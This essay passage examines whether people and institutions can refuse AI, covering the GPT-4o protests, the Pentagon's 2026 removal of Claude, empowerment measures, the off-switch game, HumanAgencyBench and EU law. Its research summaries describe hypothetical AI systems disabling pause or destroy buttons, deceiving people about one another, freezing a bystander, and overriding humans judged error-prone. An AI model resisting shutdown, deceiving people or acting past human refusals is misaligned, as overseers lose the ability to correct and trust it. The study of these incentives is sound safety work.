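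Lost choice cannot fully explain the protests, because OpenAI removed eight models on the same day in August without giving users a say, yet the lasting movement formed around GPT-4o. This may be because GPT-4o had been the default model and so had far more users, but it also suggests that people fought for choice mainly when they cared about what they had lost. The same person can object to losing the choice and also be attached to the model, just as a smoker may sincerely oppose a tobacco ban on grounds of liberty and still be unable to quit.

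On either reading, OpenAI held the power to refuse. Its users could decline GPT-5 by leaving ChatGPT, but they could not keep GPT-4o there without the company's agreement. Even after paying users got the model back, OpenAI set the terms and could withdraw them, a situation Pettit would call latitude without liberty.

The protesters had some ability to oppose the company, since by acting together they won six more months with the model. But they used that ability to keep an AI system in service. A similar campaign could obstruct a regulator trying to remove a dangerous system, especially if far more than 0.1% of users still preferred it.

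People also lost less than they would have by giving up AI altogether. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 13 February, it offered everyone who had been using it another of its models, and their old conversations moved to the new model automatically. They could carry on talking in the same app the next morning.

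## What happened when the Pentagon was ordered to stop using Claude

In 2026, leaders of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's Claude. The order came the day before a war, and many of those staff considered Claude the best AI they had. This time the customer's own leaders wanted to end the use of the AI, whereas with GPT-4o it was OpenAI that wanted to withdraw the model, and its customers could not keep it. The order tested whether a powerful institution can stop using an AI system that its people value.

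### The dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and it became the first AI model on the military's classified networks. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop all restrictions on how the military and its contractors could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

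Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He said people had to trust their military to do the right thing. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the restrictions were unnecessary, and accepting them would give a company a say in decisions that belong to the government.

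Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI made much more surveillance possible. He said the two limits covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no role in particular operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wished. The department had reason to worry, because commanders cannot easily plan around a tool that comes with its supplier's conditions, but Anthropic also had good reason not to sell its model for work it knew the model might do badly.

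On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential to the military, even though the first treated it as something the military had to get rid of.

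### The order and its dates

Anthropic did not accept. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a label officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

Sources give different dates for the designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it in February (BBC report, republished in full by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*) and made his formal determination on 3 March (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The department notified Anthropic on 4 March (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) and told the public on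 5 March (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

The detailed instructions came in a memo dated 6 March, described in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The memo reached senior leaders the following Monday. In it, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same period to stop using the products on defence work. Counting from the date of the memo, the 180 days ended on 2 September, a few days after Hegseth's six-month deadline.

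Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", and only if the unit sent her a plan for reducing the risk. Having no viable alternative to Claude is close to having lost the ability to refuse it, so a list of the requests she received would be a good guide to where units thought they could not give it up. The list would show little about whether units could work without AI, because a unit could count another company's model as a viable alternative.

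### What it cost to give up Claude

During the phase-out, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, most of them anonymously, for a report that Military Times carried. Many were reluctant to comply. One contractor said career IT staff hated the move because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. Developers expected to lose agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data. One official said staff had gone back to answering some questions about large datasets by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel.

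Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying one could take 12 to 18 months, though others spoke only of "months".

Claude was especially difficult to remove from the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use Maven, which the data company Palantir operates, to find possible targets in satellite images and drone footage. Maven's developers had built many of its workflows (series of automated tasks) with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

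Someone close to Palantir gave a more relaxed account in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, saying that it was simple to replace one model with another. Both accounts can be right, since the model is a small part of what people had to change. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, pointed out that users had also learned from experience which of Claude's answers to double-check. She worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. If so, even a quick change of supplier would leave people worse at judging when to distrust AI for a while.

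A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. The bet had some basis, since as late as 3 September a top Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Pentagon staff could get some of what they wanted by delaying, without protesting in public as GPT-4o's users had. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

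The change was easier for organisations that had never relied on one supplier. The arms maker Lockheed Martin told the Associated Press that it expected "minimal impacts" for this reason (O'Brien and Toropin). An investor in defence start-ups said ten of his companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it with another service, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

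Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war. A source told CBS News that it was mainly sorting and summarising large numbers of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. Anthropic complained in court that the department had called Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

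This wartime use of Claude does not prove that the military could not stop. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, concluded that the government's behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. If officials never thought Claude was dangerous, they had little reason to hurry, and they might have been able to stop much sooner had they been willing to accept the drawbacks.

Nobody interviewed estimated how much work was lost. Staff who liked Claude had a reason to stress the difficulties, and the officials who ordered its removal had a reason to downplay them.

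### Whether the Pentagon stopped

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports that Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. A contractor had earlier told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models may have improved in the meantime, or Michael and the contractor may have heard from different users.

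The department said on 5 October that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", in answer to a question from the BBC, whose sources had said Claude was still in wide use. According to the BBC's report in MyJoyOnline, several people familiar with the matter said the department had been using Claude as recently as the week before for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Both deadlines had passed by then, so anyone still using Claude needed an exemption or was breaking the order. The BBC could not establish the reason for the delay.

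These sources also contradict Michael about Maven. He said all of its work had moved off Claude "months ago", but they described Claude as part of the platform. Perhaps Palantir had installed the new models but left Claude available to some users, though neither side has said so. Kahn told the BBC that the time the switch took showed such systems are not "just plug and play".

By the department's account, the withdrawal took 220 days from Trump's order and finished 39 days after Hegseth's deadline. That is still much less than Saunders's 12 to 18 months. It probably helped that at least one possible replacement, xAI, had won approval for classified work in the same week as the order.

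Michael later gave a narrower description of what had stopped. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his answer: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer doesn't rule out other uses. In May he had also said that officials were handling Mythos, an Anthropic model that is particularly good at finding security flaws in software, as a separate, government-wide matter. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees had used Mythos throughout the dispute. The department probably removed Claude from its main military work by early October, but it may not have stopped using every Anthropic model for every purpose.

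### What the courts decided

The courts disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a risk, but none disputed that it could stop buying Claude. Even Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. She set aside a designation Hegseth had made under one procurement law, which covers sabotage by an adversary, and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

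Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises the opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when commanders needed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

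Katsas and Henderson worried about different parties holding the same kind of power, which Pettit would call domination. How far Anthropic had that power over the military is disputed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had installed it, and the government had stopped claiming otherwise. The appeals court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic, in turn, was vulnerable to a customer that could damage its business with other customers. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

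Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before. If Anthropic won, contractors could use Claude on defence work again, but the Pentagon would not have to buy it.

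### Refusing a supplier and refusing AI

The Pentagon's experience counts against the strongest claims that organisations cannot reverse their dependence on an AI system, such as Minsky's comparison with cutting off the food supply. Claude was part of the military's main intelligence platform, staff did not want to lose it, and the country was at war. The department still removed it from that work within about seven months.

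Some conditions made it easier to stop using Claude, however. Hegseth could threaten people's careers, while the managers of a clinic have less of this power because their doctors can leave for another clinic. Anthropic also cooperated, where another supplier might have made the change painful. Amodei said he did not want troops to lose important tools in the middle of combat. Above all, other companies were ready to sell the department something similar. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

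To replace one AI supplier with another, an organisation needs a comparable product, permission to install it and time to rebuild what it had built around the old one. An organisation that refuses AI altogether needs enough people with the right skills to do the work without it, and has to accept slower results or leave some of the work undone. The Pentagon had to meet only the requirements for replacing a supplier. It could compare Claude with ChatGPT and Grok, whereas the managers in the worked example of the clinic compared the program with their doctors' unaided work.

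The Pentagon's reliance on AI in general may have grown while it was removing Claude. One official told Vincent that he no longer met with staff about a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another complained that the department's AI platform lagged behind the Claude subscription he paid for at home, which let him do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the platform more than its models, because it did not let him build agents or connect AI to his inbox.

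Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, and he was surely right that having several protects the military if one company falls behind or has a dispute with the government. But this protection could make AI as a whole harder to refuse. Commanders who can replace one model with another have less reason to pay for analysts who can work without AI. Without those analysts, they would have no remedy for a fault that all the models shared. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so a general who distrusted Claude because nobody could explain its answers would have the same reason to distrust ChatGPT.

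Changing supplier may not have freed the department from the conditions it objected to either. OpenAI says its own defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Having several suppliers gives the department more bargaining power, but if they all insisted on the same limits, it would have to accept them or do without the best commercial models.

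The case also provides little evidence about whether an institution would notice that a helpful system was harming it. Hegseth wanted to keep using Claude and ordered its removal because of a dispute with Anthropic over the terms, not because it worked badly or because analysts were losing their skills. Had Anthropic agreed to all lawful uses, the department would probably have become more dependent on Claude, and nobody would have learned how hard it was to remove.

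The return to Excel is the only part of this account in which people worked without AI, and it suggests that some staff could still query data by hand. A fuller test would have one unit prepare its intelligence briefs for a week with every language model switched off. If Montgomery's figures are right, a unit that selects targets would process far fewer of them. Its commanders would then have to decide whether they could accept that, a decision they didn't face when they switched from Claude to ChatGPT.

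## Designing AI systems that preserve the power to refuse

A commander or a clinic manager can give up AI only if people can still do enough of the work without it. Some researchers want to build AI systems that help preserve this option by trying to keep many outcomes within people's reach, either alongside or instead of carrying out particular requests. To train such a system, they need a numerical measure of how much people are able to do.

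### Counting what a person can bring about

The best-known number of this kind is *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as a channel capacity, which is the engineers' term for the most information that a telephone line or other channel can carry. Here the channel runs from a person's actions to the later state of the world:

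*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′) = max [*H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)]

*A* is what the person does and *S*′ is the state that follows. *H*(*S*′) is an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty left once the observer knows what the person did. The difference, *I*, is the information the action carries about the outcome. *E* is the maximum of *I* over all the ways the person could choose among her actions. If nothing she does makes a difference, *E* is zero. If she can reliably bring about any one of *k* outcomes, *E* is log₂ *k*, so each doubling of her options adds one bit.

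Suppose a woman can reach eight outcomes on her own, which gives her 3 bits. With an assistant, she can reach sixteen. After some years she is out of practice, and if she refused the assistant, she could reach only four.

| | Outcomes within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Before she adopts the assistant | 8 | 3 bits |
| While she uses it | 16 | 4 bits |
| If she then refuses it | 4 | 2 bits |

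An assistant that maximises her empowerment uses the 4-bit figure, because it counts the outcomes she can reach while it is working. Refusing is one of her possible actions, but if the four outcomes it leads to are already among the sixteen, they add nothing to the total. Her score would still be 4 bits if refusing left her with a single outcome. A rule against leaving her with less empowerment than she started with would not help either, because she started with 3 bits and now has 4. The fall from 3 bits to 2 affects the assistant's choices only if its objective also counts what she could do without the assistant.

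Empowerment has other weaknesses as a guide to what people want. It doesn't reflect how much the options matter, so a choice among sixteen brands of toothpaste scores 4 bits, the same as a choice among sixteen careers. It also counts every option as if the person could make full use of it, so an assistant could raise her score by offering more choices than she could compare.

### An AI that aims to increase human power

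Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals. Their AI, which they call a robot, doesn't try to work out what a person wants. It considers a wide range of goals she might have and estimates, for each one, the probability *C* that she would reach it if she tried. The estimate allows for her mistakes, her habits and what she expects other people to do, and it counts success for less the longer it takes. Her power in bits is then

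*I* = log₂ (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*ₙ²)

Squaring the probabilities favours options that a person can count on. Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of achieving each of four goals has zero bits, because each squared probability is a quarter, the four quarters add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The formula also discourages the robot from overwhelming people with options, because if a longer list makes a person choose badly, each *C* falls and her power may fall too.

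To combine several people's power, the robot divides 1 by each person's effective number of options, adds the results and tries to keep the sum small. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot left one of them with a single option, her fraction would rise to 1, and the sum would exceed 1 however many options the other person gained. The robot therefore has no reason to take away one person's last real choice to give another person more options. It treats different times in a similar way, so years in which people have great power do not easily make up for years in which they have very little, and it gives less weight to the distant future.

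*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from a list of requirements, such as that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement. In both papers the robot maximises its score only "softly", meaning that it chooses better-scoring actions more often but does not always choose the best. The measure will miss some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised it might do great damage to those aspects.

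The 2025 paper includes one small experiment. A simulated human in a grid world wants to reach a green square, but a locked door blocks the path. The robot does not know which square the human wants to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is a good demonstration that an AI can help without guessing a person's goal, though in a world this small, opening the door was almost the only useful thing it could do. The 2026 paper reports no experiments.

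Calculations on simple cases suggest that the robot would often respect people's decisions. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot gains by asking her to confirm once before it acts, which raises the chance that it does what she meant from 90% to about 99%. It would not keep asking forever, because then she would never get what she wanted.

The results are less reassuring when people want the robot to stop. Heitzig and Potham imagine that it has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. In most cases it would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because its destruction would end its help for good. It would also disable the pause button if it expected people to press it too often. In one case from the 2026 paper, a person has 100 options while the robot is active and 90 while it is paused, and a working pause button counts as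 one more option. The robot leaves the button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven.

This limit falls as people become more dependent. By the same formula, if the woman with sixteen outcomes could still reach eight alone, she could pause her assistant about 7% of the time. Once she could reach only four, the limit would be under 3%. The assistant would have more reason to disable the button because its earlier help had left her less able to cope without it.

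Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing dependence by making the robot assume that it may break down at any time. Suppose the woman's assistant could teach her as it helped, so that she could reach twelve outcomes with it and eight without it. If it gave weight only to the time when it was working, it would instead give her sixteen outcomes with it and let her skills fade. It would switch to teaching once the time without it made up more than a seventh of the total weight. Even a small assumed chance of breakdown can be enough for this. If the assistant gives each step 1% less weight than the one before and expects a 1% chance of permanent breakdown at each step, about half the total weight falls on her life without it.

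This seems the most promising idea in the two papers for preserving refusal, because it makes the assistant account for the bottom row of the table. It does not matter whether the assistant fails or she rejects it. But nobody has tested the idea, and the assistant would need to know how quickly her skills fade without practice, which researchers have hardly begun to measure. The assistant would also still have some reason, though a weaker one, to disable the pause button.

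Heitzig and Potham discuss other incentives that people may not like. The robot might gain more power than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would withhold a pill that could put someone in a permanent coma unless the chance of that person taking it was tiny. In one of their calculations, the chance had to be below one in a million at each step. The robot might also deceive people about one another. In their example, two people can each cooperate or hold out. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goals, but either would do better by holding out while the other cooperates. The robot's best plan is to convince each person that the other will hold out. Both then cooperate because it seems the less bad choice.

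Heitzig and Potham add that the robot would do these things only when they increased total human power, so it is not clear whether they are undesirable. But the deception is more clearly undesirable than this suggests. People can oppose an AI system together only if they have a fair idea of what others will do, and a robot with this objective could discourage a protest by misleading each person about how many would join. On Pettit's account, a robot that could do this unchecked would dominate people. Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the robot when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own beliefs about them, and they call for independent experts to look for further faults in the approach.

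### What happens to people the assistant does not serve

Most work on empowerment considers one assistant and one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that serves one user while a bystander tries to pursue her own goals nearby. An office example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms. Its objective gives no weight to the plans of the manager's colleagues, so it can obstruct them without being designed to.

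Yang and colleagues built random 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when one of them gets there, a new goal appears somewhere else. The assistant can clear boxes out of the user's way or leave them blocking the bystander. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

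They also proved that this must happen under a certain condition. Some of the assistant's actions give the user more influence and the bystander less. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the random one would, and each reduces the bystander's power by at least 0.2 bits. If everything else it does gives her back less than 2 bits, she ends up with less power. The theorem follows almost directly from adding up the gains and losses, but it shows that the harm depends on how often the assistant takes such actions as well as on whether its environment makes them possible.

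The experiments covered 100 layouts for each type of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

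Among the assistants that maximised empowerment, the two most capable types harmed the bystander least often. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. The objective made the largest difference when the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant serving an inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The empowerment-maximising assistant planned for a bystander who moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze her.

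One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them also did harm in a less obvious way, by staying on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander in a corner where a box had trapped her from the start, because freeing her did nothing for the user. This counts as disempowering her because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free her by luck. But she would have been no better off with no assistant, so the percentages mix harm with failure to help.

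Yang and colleagues tested an assistant whose objective was the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 110 layouts, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106. The shared objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user reached her goals less often. The researchers weighted both people equally but say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Heitzig and Potham's formula would put more weight on whoever had less power, though nobody has tried it on these layouts.

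The user's ability to refuse the assistant does not help the bystander. The manager's colleagues cannot switch off someone else's scheduling program, and they may not know why they can never find a room. They would need a way to oppose the program, such as an office rule limiting how many rooms one person may book.

### Why an assistant would accept a "no"

An assistant might also let people stop it because they may have information it lacks. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this idea in 2017 with the *off-switch game*. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is good for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to stop it.

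In a simplified version, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who always judges correctly will allow the good actions and stop the bad ones, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The assistant gains 4 by leaving the decision to her, so it has no reason to disable its off switch.

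Real people make mistakes. If the person stops a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*.

| How often the person is wrong | Value of deferring to her | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 2 |
| 10% of the time | 5 | 2 |
| 40% of the time | 2 | 2 |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 2 |

If she is wrong 40% of the time, deferring to her has no advantage, and beyond that the assistant expects to do better by ignoring her. The threshold is 40% because that is how often the assistant's own proposals are bad, and when gains and losses are equal, deferring helps only if the person is wrong less often than the assistant. If the assistant improved until 95% of its proposals were good, acting alone would be worth 9, and deferring would help only if the person was wrong less than 5% of the time.

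An assistant would therefore have less reason to accept a "no" if AI improved or human judgement weakened. The studies of doctors and students don't settle whether using AI wears away people's judgement over the years. If it does, an assistant that helps people would gradually weaken its own reason to accept their refusals.

Overruling the doctor can make patients safer if the assistant reads scans better than she does. But the assistant has to rely on its own estimate of how good it is, and a faulty assistant may get that wrong. Suppose it estimates that 95% of its proposals are good when the true figure is still 60%, and the doctor is wrong 10% of the time. It will act alone and achieve 2, when deferring would have achieved 5. The argument for deference therefore fails when people most need to refuse. To preserve the power to refuse despite such a fault, a designer has to make the assistant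 accept a stop order even when it calculates that the order is a mistake.

### How chatbots treat their users' agency

Chatbots can leave users more or less able to run their own lives. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future by acting on her surroundings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 graded the replies.

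| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for important information that the user left out | 24% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, instead of steering the user towards money | 42% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in a long paragraph | 40% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39% |
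| Encourage Learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33% |

Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help working out why a figure keeps falling, without being told the answer directly. One Claude model suggested a small experiment and asked guiding questions, and it earned all 10 points. Another explained the answer outright and scored zero.

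The average of 34% for encouraging learning is especially poor given that the simulated students had asked not to be told the answer. The typical reply worked through the solution step by step and gave the answer at the end. Developers often train models to produce correct answers, and this training seems to have outweighed the user's request.

No company's models did well on everything. Anthropic's scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%, compared with 56% for Meta's. xAI's models were the best at correcting misinformation, at 51%, but also the most willing to make important decisions for users. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions improves some of these behaviours and worsens others. A model that follows instructions will respect a user's odd preference, but it will also decide whether she should leave her job if asked.

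Newer models were not reliably better. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, while several of the latest scored between 62% and 81%. But for maintaining social boundaries, the Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% and the Claude 4 models only between 12% and 24%. The earlier scores show that a company could build a model that maintained these boundaries. Developers evidently can't assume that a more capable model will retain the good behavior of the previous one.

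People may disagree with the test's criteria for what supports agency. A lonely user might say that she is exercising her agency by choosing a chatbot as a companion. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, an individual's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI grader's scores agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. This supports using the grader, but the weak agreement among raters suggests that people have no settled view for it to match. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

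The main limitation in measuring the ability to refuse is that each test consists of one message and one reply. A model could ask good questions every day for years while its user forgot how to work without it. The six behaviours also don't include how an assistant responds when someone wants to stop using it.

### What developers tell their models about dependence

Some AI companies publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that relying on Claude can be fine if the person would approve of that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. The constitution says Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably tell that depending on it is bad for them. It also says Claude should give emotional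 support to people who seek it while helping them find other sources of support.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gained a section on users' ties to the real world in October 2025. The section tells the assistant to support people's connections with others and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. The Model Spec also tells models not to pursue aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

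Both companies' rules are stricter about emotional dependence than about lost skill. Anthropic's standard is whether users would approve of their reliance on reflection. This leaves adults free to delegate if they are happy to, but it is hard to apply to someone who does not realise what she is losing. An accountant who wrongly believes she could still do the books by hand would approve of her reliance, and Claude cannot check that belief in a conversation about tax. Applying the standard to one user at a time also leaves out the loss to a clinic or a profession when every member makes the same reasonable choice to delegate.

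Anthropic's constitution addresses the weakness in the off-switch game by asking Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Claude may object to an order to stop, but it should not lie or resist to avoid obeying. If training instills this commitment, Claude will accept a "no" regardless of how often it thinks people are wrong. But the rule mainly protects the power of Anthropic and others with proper authority to correct the model. It does not ensure that a clinic using Claude keeps enough trained doctors to do without it.

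These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but a model may behave differently. HumanAgencyBench tested models from 2025 and earlier, so it cannot show whether the 2026 constitution changed Claude's behaviour. The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed also predate the constitution. Repeating both studies on newer models would show whether behaviour had moved closer to the rules, but proving that the rules caused the change would take more work.

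Developers could also test whether an assistant helps users who want to stop using it. Simulated users could say they plan to give up the assistant and ask for help. A good assistant would describe honestly what they stood to lose, help them practise the skills they would need and make it easy to take their records elsewhere. A company that profits from keeping its customers has little reason to train for this unless customers or regulators ask for the test results.

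## Laws and institutions that keep refusal possible

AI companies have little reason to make their products easy to give up, so lawmakers and ethicists have proposed rules to protect people who want to refuse AI. Most of these rules give someone a right to say no, but whether that person can use it often depends on things the rules don't cover, such as how many doctors can still read a scan without AI.

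### Overruling a system under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, contains the clearest legal right to overrule AI. It covers "high-risk" AI, including systems for hiring, credit checks and policing, and many medical devices. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them in a particular case, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

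These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The clinic's scan-reading program would probably fall under the later date.

Even then, Article 14 would do little for the clinic, which already has an off switch. The article requires a way to stop the machine safely, but it doesn't require that the clinic be able to operate without it.

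The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias has a similar weakness, since a doctor can know about the bias and still miss what the program misses. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had great difficulty recognising systematically biased AI models, even when they saw explanations of the models' output. A regulator could test whether an override works in practice by showing doctors output with deliberate errors.

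Suppliers pay for the controls, and clinics pay for the overseers' time. Every supplier in the EU will face the same rule, so no European clinic can save money by buying a version without an override. But a clinic could still undercut its rivals by giving doctors so little time per scan that they rarely disagree with the program, which would be much harder for an inspector to detect than a missing override.

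### When a human signature is not enough

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

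The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule easily by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The main ruling on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency disclosed her score but kept secret how it weighted the factors behind it, and argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

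The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023). According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* by the law firm Bristows, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

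This is one of the few legal rules that depend on whether people actually exercise judgement. If the same reasoning applied to medicine, a clinic whose doctors almost always signed the program's diagnosis might be making automated decisions, though this is still uncertain. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject* (van Kolfschooten, 2024), the answer depends on how much weight the doctor gives to the AI's output, which courts would probably have to examine case by case.

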